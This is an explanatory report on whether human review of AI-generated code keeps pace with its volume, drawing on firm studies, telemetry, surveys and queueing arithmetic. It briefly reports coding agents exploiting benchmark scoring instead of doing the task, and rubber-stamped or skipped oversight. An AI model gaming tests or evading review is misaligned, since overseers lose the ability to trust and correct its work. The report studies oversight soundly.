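# Human review of language model output: capacity, formal specification and the incentives behind volume

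## What human review does and the arithmetic of keeping up

A language model is a program that generates text, including computer code. People use language models to draft scientific papers, court filings, bug reports, code changes and answers to everyday questions. A person or another program reviews much of the finished output before anyone uses it, and can reject it or ask for changes. Human review is still the main safeguard for much of what models produce.

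Oversight is the ability to notice that a system is going wrong and correct it. Review is one way to exercise it, and a company can also watch a system while it runs or limit what it may access. Models write far faster than people read, which raises the question of how long any of these methods can work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether human oversight of AI research can keep pace as AI speeds that research up, and proposes metrics for finding out. Software has the best data so far, because companies record each change and who approved it.

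### From generation to use

Suppose an online shop wants to accept returns for 30 days instead of 14. An engineer gives the job to a coding agent, a language model that can open files, edit them and run commands by itself. The agent searches the shop's code, changes four files, writes and runs some tests, and opens a pull request, a proposed change to a program submitted for approval. Meta calls this a diff. The pull request shows the old lines beside the new ones, with a short description of what the change is for.

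Automated checks usually come next. A test runs the program on an input somebody chose and compares the result with the one they expected. Other programs scan the change for known weaknesses, such as a password left in the code or an unsafe outside component. The code-hosting site GitHub now runs such scans on agents' changes before the pull request is final, according to *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026), a survey of research on coding agents.

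Then a colleague reviews the change by reading it. The colleague may ask why the agent touched a fourth file, ask for a rewrite, or approve the change. After approval, the engineer merges it into the shop's code. The shop may release it in stages, starting with one customer in a hundred, so that a fault does little harm before someone notices. After release, programs monitor the live system for crashes, slow pages or odd totals, and engineers can withdraw a change that causes trouble.

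These checks catch different things. Suppose the agent counts the 30 days from the date of the order, while the shop's policy counts them from delivery. The agent's tests contain the same mistake, so they pass. The security scans find nothing because there is no security problem. Nothing crashes, so a staged release reveals little, and the fault surfaces only when customers whose parcels arrived late complain. A reviewer who knows the policy could catch it in a minute. The same reviewer might easily miss that the new code slows the returns page under heavy traffic, which monitoring would show on the first busy afternoon.

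Most of these safeguards are absent outside software. A court filing has no test suite, and nobody can try it on a small share of judges first. A chat answer goes straight to the person who asked, who is its only reviewer.

### What review is for

The most obvious purpose of review is to find faults. The detection rate of a review is the share of faulty outputs that it catches, and an escaped fault is one that passes review and reaches use. If review had no other purpose, keeping up would depend only on whether some other check had a detection rate as good as a person's.

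Houck (2026) argues in *What are code reviews even for?* that review was always also a way for teams to share knowledge of their own code, spread an understanding of how its parts fit together, and teach junior engineers how experienced ones think. Much of this happened without anyone planning it. Osmani (2026) writes in *Agentic Code Review* that review kept pace because senior engineers could read code faster than juniors could write it, and that the team learned the system as a side effect of reading one another's changes.

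Review also makes a named person responsible for each approval. If the change breaks something, that person had the chance to stop it and can explain why they did not. The February 2026 essay *The Final Bottleneck* bases its case on this responsibility, arguing that if machines cannot be accountable, people have to answer for what machines write and therefore need to understand it. Osmani makes the same point in practical terms, noting that a person, not the model, has to be on call when a system fails at three in the morning.

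An automated reviewer could serve one of these purposes and fail the others, for example by finding faults very well while nobody on the team learns anything. Houck reports that the engineers behind RADAR, a system at Meta that automates review of lower-risk changes, recognise this trade-off and advise companies to watch for a loss of shared knowledge. How much the loss matters depends on who is writing the software. Osmani observes that someone building a prototype alone has no team to share knowledge with, and that a fault in a program without users harms nobody.

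Coding agents also change the reviewer's job, because the reviewer may be the first person who has to understand the code. The author of a human-written change already understands it, but someone who asks an agent for a change may never read the result. Osmani quotes a developer who said that reviewing an agent's pull request made them "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". The agent may well have weighed several designs, but its reasoning is usually lost once the change is ready, so the reviewer has to work out the intention from the code.

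### How much of the code models write

Anthropic and Google both report that AI writes most of their new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's newly merged code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Google's figure counts code that engineers approved, so that code had already gone through some kind of human review.

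The share is probably lower elsewhere, though nobody has measured it for the industry as a whole. Alongside Google's number, EconoTimes cites a Sonar survey in which 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. The survey figure relies on memory and covers an earlier year, and "significantly assisted" includes a lot of code that a person mostly wrote.

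A share also doesn't measure how much people still take part. Google's safety and security report on one of its models, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is more useful on this point. It reports that some components of AI research are becoming automated while humans remain involved. The news site Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) that about 88% of code changes at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, still needed a human to steer or contribute. This figure doesn't measure how many changes people read. Someone can read and approve a change without having steered the agent that wrote it, so the other 12% did not necessarily go in unread. Someone can also steer an agent for an hour without reading much of the code it produces.

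OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August 2026, coding agents in the company's research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. But over the six months to mid-August, people intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Each intervention takes some of the attention that people also need for review.

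Whether reviewers can keep up depends more on growth in volume than on the share. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Houck reports that at Meta, significant lines per change landed by a person rose 106% over a year, and changes per developer per month rose 51%. If the two figures cover the same changes, code per developer roughly tripled (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1), and agents accounted for more than 80% of the growth.

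### The argument that reading cannot keep up

Put into premises, the worry runs as follows.

- The output of models is growing faster than the amount of output that people read.
- A person's speed of reading with understanding is nearly fixed, and so are the hours available for it.
- No other check can replace reading.
- Therefore either some output has to wait, or some of it goes into use without an adequate check.

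The claims about growth and reading speed are enough to show that some output will eventually wait or go unread. If output keeps growing faster than people's capacity to read it, it must at some point exceed that capacity, however good tests and scans are. The claim that nothing replaces reading makes this alarming, because it implies that unread code is unchecked. If code could be checked in other ways, leaving it unread might be no worse than leaving a calculator's long division unread.

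Almost everyone accepts that output is growing, but lines of code exaggerate the growth. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold rise "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Osmani cites an analysis by the software-analytics firm GitClear in which daily users of AI produced about four times as much code as non-users, while their real productivity was only about 12% above their own level a year earlier. This suggests that much of the new code adds little value, yet reviewers still have to check it. However, they only have to keep up with the code people submit, which is less than what models generate. Bhati cites a Stanford dataset of 6,000 real sessions with coding agents in which only 44% of the code the agents produced survived into the changes that users saved.

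Osmani says people read no faster than they did when they first used screens, which is hard to deny as a claim about eyes and brains. But review depends on more than reading speed, and engineers are trying to make it faster. Osmani expects that reviewers would spend much less effort guessing an agent's intentions if it attached a note saying what it was trying to do and which options it had ruled out. *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati at the software company Salesforce, describes a tool that groups the related parts of a large change so that reviewers need not go through it file by file. It is a separate question whether such aids let people understand more code per hour or only make them feel that they do. For now, agents may be slowing reviewers down, since they submit larger changes with less explanation.

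The sharpest disagreement is over whether other checks can replace reading. Tests are the obvious candidate, but they can fail correct programs and pass incorrect ones. Bhati cites an OpenAI audit of a well-known coding benchmark, which examined 138 tasks that one leading model did not consistently solve. Of these tasks, 59.4% had serious defects in their tests or problem descriptions, so a correct program could fail. In a benchmark of very long tasks, agents exploited the scoring in 13.8% of attempts, finding a shortcut to a passing grade instead of doing the task. Both results come from benchmarks, and a company's own tests may be better or worse. But they show that whether a program passes depends on the quality of the test as well as the program.

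Review by another model is the more serious alternative to human review. When Anthropic ran an automated reviewer over its past changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its claude.ai website, though it would have missed the rest. Skilled engineers had missed the bugs the tool would have caught, which is evidence against treating human review as the gold standard. Bhati questions what independent evidence remains that a change is sound if one model writes it and another approves it. Bhati proposes requiring more kinds of evidence as the risk rises, rather than having people read every line, which would limit agents' output to the speed of human readers. A correction to the documentation would need little evidence, while a dangerous change would need a mixture of independent tests, scans, a review by the code's owner and a staged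 release.

Osmani argues that the volume of code has already ended the practice of a human reading every line. He thinks people should save their attention for changes where a mistake would be serious, and for deciding whether a change was worth making at all, which no tool does. *The Final Bottleneck* reluctantly accepts that machines should review what machines write, but foresees people rubber-stamping the results each morning. It expects people to find ways of taking responsibility for what they ship, because society will demand it, but doesn't claim to know how. A program can also check a mathematical proof that code meets an exact specification, though somebody still has to read the specification.

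### The arithmetic of a backlog

Review capacity is the amount of output that reviewers can examine properly in a given time. When more than that arrives, the backlog grows for as long as the excess lasts. *The Final Bottleneck* compares this to a bathtub, where a bigger tub only delays the overflow. Delays become long well before arrivals reach capacity, though, which the comparison does not show.

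The simplest model of a queue shows why. Take one reviewer who handles pull requests in order of arrival. They arrive at random moments, and the time each one takes varies at random around an average S. The reviewer's utilisation, written ρ, is arrivals divided by capacity, so at ρ = 0.8 the reviewer is busy 80% of the time. Let T be the average time from submission to a finished review, and L the average number of pull requests in the system. A new arrival has to wait for the L ahead of it and then for its own review, so

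T = S × (L + 1).

In any stable queue, L also equals the arrival rate multiplied by T. The arrival rate multiplied by S is just ρ, so substituting for L gives T = S + ρT, and therefore

T = S / (1 − ρ).

At 80% load a pull request takes 5 service times on average, at 95% it takes 20, and at 99% it takes 100. Going from 80% to 95% requires only 19% more submissions but quadruples the delay. If a review takes an hour and the reviewer sets aside two hours a day for reviewing, the average pull request goes from two and a half working days to ten. These delays occur because requests arrive in bunches, and a reviewer with nothing to read on a quiet morning cannot save that time for the afternoon, when six requests arrive together. Several reviewers who share a queue have shorter delays than the formula predicts at moderate loads, but their delays also grow without limit as the load approaches 100%.

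An invented team of ten reviewers, each reading 300 lines an hour for two hours a day, can review 6,000 lines a day. When the company's engineers submit 5,000 lines a day, the load is 83% and the queue is tolerable. Then the engineers adopt coding agents, and submissions rise to 7,200 lines a day. The formula no longer applies because there is no stable average to compute, and the backlog grows by 1,200 lines a day. After 20 working days it reaches 24,000 lines, which would take the whole team four working days to review, so a pull request that joins the end of the queue waits at least that long. Meanwhile, other changes alter the same files. *The Final Bottleneck* describes the result in open-source projects, where many pull requests become too outdated to merge and their creators may have lost interest.

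Each row of the table considers one way the team could keep up, used on its own. The middle column shows what the team would need to match 7,200 lines a day exactly, and the right-hand column shows what it would need to bring the load back to the original 83%.

| Way out | To match the new output exactly | To restore the old load |
|---|---|---|
| Read faster | 360 lines an hour | 432 lines an hour |
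| Leave some output unread | 1,200 lines a day (a sixth) | 2,200 lines a day (almost a third) |
| Add reviewers | 2 more | 5 more |
| Review for longer | 2 h 24 min a day each | 2 h 53 min a day each |
| Limit submissions | 6,000 lines a day | 5,000 lines a day |

Hiring only the two people in the middle column would leave the queue still growing, because a team at exactly 100% load has no slack to recover from a busy day. The right-hand column shows what a 44% rise in output realistically requires, and the choices there are less comfortable.

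This result depends heavily on the assumed review rate of 300 lines an hour, a round number chosen for the example rather than measured. At 200 lines an hour, the team could read only 4,000 lines a day and would have been falling behind before the agents arrived. At 400, it could read 8,000 and handle the whole increase using 90% of its capacity. The right rate also depends on the code, since a reviewer can glance over a page of routine settings but may need an afternoon for a page that moves customers' money.

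The two hours a day are, if anything, generous. Houck reports earlier research in which developers said they would ideally spend about 7% of their time on review. In a 40-hour week that is 2.8 hours, or 34 minutes a day, which would let the ten reviewers read about 1,700 lines a day. Appajodu and Boyapati report that pull requests at Salesforce regularly passed 1,000 lines once engineers were using AI. At 300 lines an hour, reading one of those takes more than three hours and twenty minutes, which exceeds a reviewer's two hours for the day. But the time reviewers there spent on the largest pull requests levelled off or fell, which the two engineers take as a sign that people had stopped engaging with the changes.

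Some projects limit submissions. *The Final Bottleneck* gives the example of Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests unless they come from people its maintainers trust. OpenClaw, another open-source project, had more than 2,500 open pull requests at the time. A limit has a visible drawback, since good changes wait or never arrive, and somebody has to decide to impose it. Hiring reviewers also has a visible drawback and requires a decision. Reviewers can start skimming without anyone deciding that they should. A reviewer with a full queue spends ten seconds on a line instead of twelve, the backlog stops growing, and the record of approvals looks the same as before.

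## Slower review or skipped review: what happened when coding agents arrived

When a team receives more pull requests than it can read, either changes wait for review and reviewers' time limits how much the team ships, or some changes go into use without review or after an approval that took a few seconds. A company can also give up human review on purpose. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." They also note that the security group OWASP and the Debian project require human review of every pull request.

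A long review queue wastes much of the time that coding agents save. Skipping review removes a safeguard, and a team may not notice the loss for months. Company records can help show whether reviews were delayed or skipped.

| Measure | If review holds | If review gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Time from submission to approval | Rises | Stays flat or falls |
| Share of changes merged without review | Stays flat | Rises |
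| Comments and revisions per change | Stay level or rise | Fall |
| Finished work | Rises more slowly than code written | Keeps pace with code written |
| Faults per change after release | Stay flat or fall | Rise, unless the code improves or other checks catch them |

None of these measures is enough on its own to tell whether review slowed down or was skipped. Average waiting time can rise in a company where a third of changes skip review, because the other two thirds wait longer. The amount of finished work can stay flat because the extra code was useless, no matter how carefully people reviewed it.

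### Firms where approval takes longer

The best evidence that review holds up comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026). They use records from Jellyfish, a company that sells analytics about engineering teams. The records combine activity on GitHub, tasks in the tracking program Jira, calendar entries and the use of AI tools. The figures in the paper's August and November versions come from different sets of firms.

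The August version covers 718 firms and about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026. It uses a staggered difference-in-differences design, which relies on firms having adopted AI tools at different times. The economists compare each adopter's change after adoption with the change over the same months at firms that had not adopted. If pull requests rose 35% at adopters and 12% at the others, for example, the estimated effect would be about 23 percentage points. The subtraction removes whatever affected all firms equally, but the method works only if adopters would have followed the same trend as the other firms had they not adopted. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because the adoption date depends on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. The estimate would be too high if firms tended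 to buy agents just as they began a push to write more software.

After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose 30%, pull requests 23% and commits (smaller saved sets of changes) 20%. Earlier AI assistants, which suggest code while an engineer types, had much weaker effects. To measure finished work, the economists counted resolved Jira issues, which close once the code is live, and completed epics, which are whole features or projects. Both rose slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. The estimates rule out only an increase above 12%, so a smaller one is still possible. To check whether each issue now involved more work, the economists predicted how long each would take an engineer. The average did not change.

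They attribute the gap to review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. In their model, AI lets engineers write more code but can also change its quality. If the code gets worse, reviewers have more pull requests to read and each one takes longer.

The queueing formula from the previous section, T = S / (1 − ρ), shows how more pull requests and longer reviews combine to increase delay. If a reviewer is busy 60% of the time, an average pull request takes 2.5 service times. With 23% more pull requests, the reviewer is busy 74% of the time and the average rises to 3.8. If each review also takes 20% longer, an invented figure, the reviewer is busy 89% of the time and the average rises to 10.5 of the original service times. A modest fall in quality can therefore add more delay than the extra volume does.

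The November version covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers and reports larger effects. Woodruff (2026) summarises its results in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*.

| | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Data run to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code after adopting agents | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant rise; more than +12% ruled out | +13.7%, borderline significant |

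The newer version's estimate for finished work is slightly above the ceiling in the August version. Better agents in the summer of 2026 or the change in which firms were sampled could explain the difference. The claim that agents add nothing to finished work therefore has less support, though code still grows about three times as fast as finished work.

The November figures on review fit the first outcome well. The time from submission to approval rose 56.1%. Pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and the review then took 58.5% longer. Comments per change rose 38.6%. Most of the firms, 79.1%, had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing and commenting. The economists estimate that firms moved labour from coding to review, with labour spent on coding falling 22.7% and labour spent on review rising 43.4%.

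Bug reports per developer did not change significantly, even though each developer was submitting more pull requests. This suggests fewer reported bugs per change, which would be surprising if reviewers had widely stopped reading. The day before he read the paper, Woodruff had published an essay claiming that most overloaded teams end up rubber-stamping, and he withdrew the claim after seeing these results. He still cautions, reasonably, that companies that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that counting bug reports is a poor substitute for counting outages. An average across firms can also hide teams that gave up on review while others became stricter.

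Hiring would not quickly relieve the queue. In the November data, someone already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews, and new employees need time to gain that familiarity. In the economists' five-year simulation, if review continues at its current pace, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises 341.4%. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions, but companies have an obvious incentive to make review faster, and reviewers can go faster by approving code without thinking about it.

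### How gains shrink between writing and release

A second group of economists, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), reached a similar result in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, using public data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. A comparison with current developers who appeared not to use AI would have been unreliable, because many use it without leaving a record.

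The researchers distinguish three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Local agents, such as Claude Code on a developer's own machine, work alongside the developer. Autonomous agents take a task and return when it is done. Developers who had adopted all three made 180% more commits and worked on 50% more projects. The number of releases, which are versions packaged for users, rose 30%.

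MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* reports these figures and a second set, for local agents alone, in which the decline is steeper. Local agents raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. The gains from autocomplete also shrink, from 228% for lines to 36% for commits and 10% for releases. A summary that puts the 741% beside the 30% mixes two different estimates.

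To explain the decline, Demirer and colleagues model software as a series of stages. Each stage combines what arrives from the previous one with human effort. How much the extra code helps depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. They estimate it at 0.25, which is low. With equal weights on the two inputs, chosen here for simplicity, the output of a stage is

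Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where X is the incoming code and H the human effort. The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) / 0.25 = −3. If X and H both start at 1, then Y is also 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by just under 26%. That is also the limit, so no amount of code achieves more unless people put in more effort or the stage needs less of it.

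The result is consistent with a backlog in review, but also with other explanations. After a change is merged, somebody still has to decide what users need, test the whole program and publish it. Developers may also write a lot of code they never intend to release. Demand may also be a limit. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps but no rise in total use during the apps' first three months.

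There are other reasons for caution. Quartz (2026) notes that code written today may ship weeks or months later and that the data leave out companies' internal software. Two of the study's three researchers, Demirer and Musolff, disclose that they are paid research consultants for Microsoft, which sells one of the tools and supplied part of the data. Any resulting bias would probably favour the tools, so this connection is not an obvious reason to doubt the small effect on releases.

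### A company that reviewed more and still fell behind

A study of a single company can show how review weakens inside a firm, which averages over hundreds of firms cannot. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized software company for 28 months, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and roughly reached the target in April 2026.

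By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer had roughly doubled. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

The human reviews that remained were also less likely to include written comments. He et al. distinguish reviews with a written comment from silent approvals. Commented reviews fell from about 39% of pull requests to about 21%, while silent approvals stayed near 50%. Nearly all the lost human reviews were therefore ones with comments, which give evidence that the reviewer read the code. A silent approval may follow a careful examination that found nothing wrong, or only a glance.

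If the baselines match, people reviewed about 2.4 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 0.68 / 0.89) and commented on about 1.7 times as many, so they were doing considerably more work even though the share they reviewed fell. The number of pull requests without any human review grew about ninefold, because their share rose from 11% to 32% while the total tripled.

Review also became slower. Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than comparable ones, even though they went through no more rounds of revision. Late in the period, the company began to approve some changes automatically. Slower review and skipped review therefore occurred together at this company, and a study that measured only one would have missed the other.

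He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-authored code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than to open a new feature there. These rough measures miss outages, slow-growing design problems and faults that take longer than two weeks to surface. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what people would have caught, or people would have found little in the reviews they skipped.

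### The Faros telemetry

The analytics company Faros published the figures most often cited as evidence that review is collapsing. Its report *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) draws on two years of records from 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. As teams went from low to high use of AI, 31.3% more pull requests were merged with no review by a person or an agent, and median time in review rose 441.5%. Faros too therefore found that review became slower and was skipped more often. Incidents, meaning failures in live systems, rose 242.7% per pull request.

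Faros compared the two quarters when each team used AI least with the two when it used AI most. Since use has been rising almost everywhere, the low quarters must usually come first. Anything else that changed over those two years, such as layoffs, growth in customers or better logging of failures, then counts as an effect of AI. Chen and Stratton's estimates are more credible because they include a comparison with teams that did not adopt AI, which Faros did not make. Faros also published only measures with a statistically significant correlation and data from at least six companies. A measure that AI left unchanged would not appear in the report, so the findings look more uniformly dramatic than the full set would.

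The incident figures are also hard to reconcile. Incidents per pull request rose to 3.43 times their earlier level, while monthly incidents rose to only 1.58 times. For both to be true of the same group, the number of pull requests would have to fall by more than half, yet merges per developer rose 16.2%. Probably the figures cover different sets of teams, or a few teams with very few incidents at the start raise the average, since going from one incident to five is a 400% increase. Either way, the figures don't show that a typical AI-assisted change is more than three times as likely to cause a failure.

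The 31.3% also needs care, because it is a relative increase and Faros gives no starting level. If it refers to the number of unreviewed merges, part of the rise comes from the 16.2% increase in merges. The unreviewed share would then have grown by about 13%, for example from 10% of merges to 11.3%.

Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026) gives newer figures from the most recent 12 months. The increase in unreviewed merges had grown to 76.3%, while the increase in incidents per pull request had shrunk to 14.5%. Monthly incidents were up 125.4%. These numbers are at least consistent with one another, since they imply that merges roughly doubled. They also suggest that the earlier tripling was a temporary effect of the transition, an accident of the sample, or both.

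Faros sells software for monitoring engineering teams and guiding their agents, so it would benefit if managers had a problem they could not see without telemetry. It presents the findings as a reason to fix code at the point where agents write it. Jellyfish has a similar commercial interest, but outside economists designed the study of its data, and the company checked the manuscript only for confidential information. The rise in unreviewed merges is the more believable part of the Faros results, because it appears in both releases and He and colleagues independently found something similar.

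### Agent pull requests on public GitHub

Anyone can check who reviewed what in public repositories, the online folders where projects keep their code. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* covers 230 merged agent pull requests from May and June 2026, all in repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. No human reviewer appeared on 44.3% of them. People had reviewed 87.5% of the merged pull requests from Cursor, 38.7% of those from OpenAI's Codex and 33.3% of those from Claude Code. The median Codex pull request merged within 11 minutes. These percentages are imprecise because there were so few pull requests per tool, and they probably reflect who uses each tool and for what as much as the tools themselves.

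Other counts are higher. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), which compares agent and human pull requests within the same repositories, found some review on 71.08% of the agents' pull requests. Only agents had reviewed 57.63% of those, so about 30% of all agent pull requests had a recorded human review. *Who Approved This?* (2026) also cites work by Park and colleagues, who found no human review on most of the AI-generated pull requests they studied.

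A missing review record doesn't prove that nobody read the change. The developer who asked for it may have read every line before merging, and GitHub wouldn't record that as a review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* makes the same point about maintainers who inspect a change without leaving a comment. Human pull requests in those repositories often lacked human review too, since agents alone had done 52.93% of the reviews there.

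*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared human and agent pull requests meant to make programs faster in five repositories. It found that 80% of the human pull requests merged, but only 41% of the agents' did. Once a third party had approved a change, about 95% merged in both groups. The gap came from unapproved pull requests, where 61% of the human ones were merged anyway, usually by their own authors, compared with 12% of the agents'.

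The data-integration project Airbyte is an extreme case. A third party approved only 17 of its 162 human pull requests of this kind, yet 152 merged. Of 97 unapproved agent pull requests, 8 merged. In another project, crewAI, the same deletion of code merged under a human author but stalled when it came from a bot account. Trusted developers could skip review, but agents with their own accounts mostly could not. A developer who submits an agent's work under their own name lets that work skip review too. *Who Approved This?* notes that an agent's identity is often visible in public repositories, so this matters more inside companies, where it may not be.

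People do seem to review some agent changes more carefully. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) found that 61.5% of agents' security-related pull requests merged, against 79.2% of human ones in the same repositories. For other changes the gap was only 6.2 percentage points. The wider gap for security is what one would expect if reviewers were more careful where mistakes do more harm, though a lower merge rate could also mean worse code. *Why AI-assisted PRs merge at half the rate of human code*, by Lines, reports an even larger gap in data from the analytics company LinearB, where AI-assisted pull requests merge less than half as often as human ones. But the company that He and colleagues studied had no gap.

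### What reviewers report

Records show when a reviewer approved a change but not whether the reviewer understood it. Newman and colleagues asked reviewers directly, first interviewing 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom they chose for their heavy review load, and then surveying a random sample of people who had recently commented on code. The survey ran from late July to late August 2026 and received 2,590 usable answers, a response rate of 9%. Three of the four researchers work at Microsoft, and the fourth did the work there as an intern.

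Of respondents who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Sixty percent said overly large pull requests had become more common, and 13% said less common. Thirty-five percent said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. This happened more often than before for 47% and less often for 19%. One interviewee said of colleagues, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

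Far fewer, 15%, said that a pull request they had wanted to review was merged without them at least half the time, and the researchers found no significant change since AI arrived. Review at this company therefore seems to have become shallower more than it has disappeared. But respondents could not report changes that were merged without their ever hearing of them.

None of the four measures of exposure to AI review was linked to less difficulty keeping up, and people who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty. The tools may still help, because the developers with the most to review may be the ones who turn to them. If developers with twice the normal load use an AI reviewer that halves their work, they would report the same difficulty as everyone else, and the correlation would be zero. The interviews support something like this, since one developer built a review agent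 after facing the prospect of eight hours of reviews a day. Respondents thought AI had helped, with 78% reporting better reviews and 4% worse ones, and 68% reporting faster reviews and 11% slower ones.

By this time 82% of respondents had used AI for review, yet more than half still found it harder to keep up than before. This suggests that providing review tools is not enough to solve the problem. The most popular remedy was to make authors review their own changes, by hand or with AI, before asking anyone else. That would help with a complaint from the interviews that some authors could not explain code their agent had written.

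A smaller survey is more reassuring about how much code gets reviewed. The publication LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. The company benefits from the finding that 45% consider review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, but it has no obvious interest in a high rate of manual review.

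Of the same respondents, 58% said they grasp the intent of such code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes tests. Review cycles had slowed for 38% and sped up for 25%, and 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that one company's AI product reviewed another's work in only about 1.6% of agent-authored pull requests on public GitHub. The two figures are compatible because the 47% can include respondents whose organisations do this for only some changes, while the 1.6% excludes agents reviewing work from the same product.

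### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement about skipped review comes from what each source counts.

| Source | What it covers | What counts as review | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplifying | Merged agent pull requests in established public repositories | A human reviewer on GitHub | 44% without |
| *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* | Agent pull requests in repositories that also have human ones | A recorded human review | About 70% without |
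| He and colleagues | Pull requests at one company | At least one human review | 32% without, up from 11% |
| Faros | Merged pull requests at its customers | Any review, human or agent | 31% more without; level not given |
| Kerner, on LeadDev | Respondents' accounts of AI-generated code | Manual review of most or all of it | 82% say it happens |

If an AI reviewed every pull request at a company and no person reviewed any, *The Acceleration Whiplash* would count none of the merges as unreviewed, while Amplifying would count all of them. A developer who carefully reads an agent's code and merges it alone could truthfully tell LeadDev that they reviewed it manually, though GitHub would show no review.

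The firms differ too. Jellyfish's customers pay to measure their engineering and may enforce review more strictly than most. Many public repositories have a single maintainer, with nobody else to review changes. The company with the doubling target rewarded its engineers for merging changes. Even studies that share a dataset can disagree. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) points out that studies of one popular collection of agent pull requests report opposite effects on the size of changes, acceptance and review effort, depending on which agents and repositories each study includes.

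The studies also measure harm differently. Chen and Stratton count bug reports per developer, Faros counts incidents per pull request, and He and colleagues count reversals. If each developer merges twice as many changes and each change is as safe as before, bugs per developer double, while incidents per pull request and the share of changes reversed stay flat. The total number of incidents, which is what customers notice, also doubles.

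Merge rules may explain more than any of this. If a second person must approve each change, extra volume has to wait or reviewers have to approve faster. Where authors can merge their own work, as they routinely did at Airbyte, the extra changes go in without a queue and without anyone else reading them. No study here compares otherwise similar teams under the two rules, so this remains a conjecture. Companies could test it on their own records, but many would have to start collecting them. In the LeadDev survey, 24% said their organisations track no review metrics, and only 22% said they track defects that escape into production.

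## Effective review and approval in name only

A merge rule can require a second person to approve every change without ensuring that they read it. An approval is in name only when a person's approval is recorded but was not based on an examination that could have led to rejection. Nobody can identify such approvals from the approval record alone, so finding them requires an account of what makes review effective.

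### What an effective reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if the person meets four conditions:

- **Causal power**: the person can change the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives no causal power.
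- **Epistemic access**: the person knows enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control**: the person can decide on any of the available actions and carry it out, which requires being alert and able to concentrate.
- **Fitting intentions**: the person wants to do the job properly.

On this account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, and an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has the right intentions. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. This makes the definition flexible but hard to test, because whenever a reviewer misses a fault, one can say that the reviewer did not know enough. The conditions are more useful for finding out why a review failed than for predicting how many faults it will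 catch.

Suppose a colleague's coding agent opens a pull request of 2,000 lines at half past four, and the team wants to release it at five. At the 300 lines an hour assumed earlier, reading it would take six hours and forty minutes. To finish in half an hour, the reviewer would have to read more than one line a second. The reviewer can reject the change, so they have causal power, at least formally, but they lack epistemic access to most of the code. Their self-control is doubtful after a full day's work. They may have good intentions, but if they also promised a customer the release, they have a role conflict, which Sterz and colleagues list among the things that undermine oversight.

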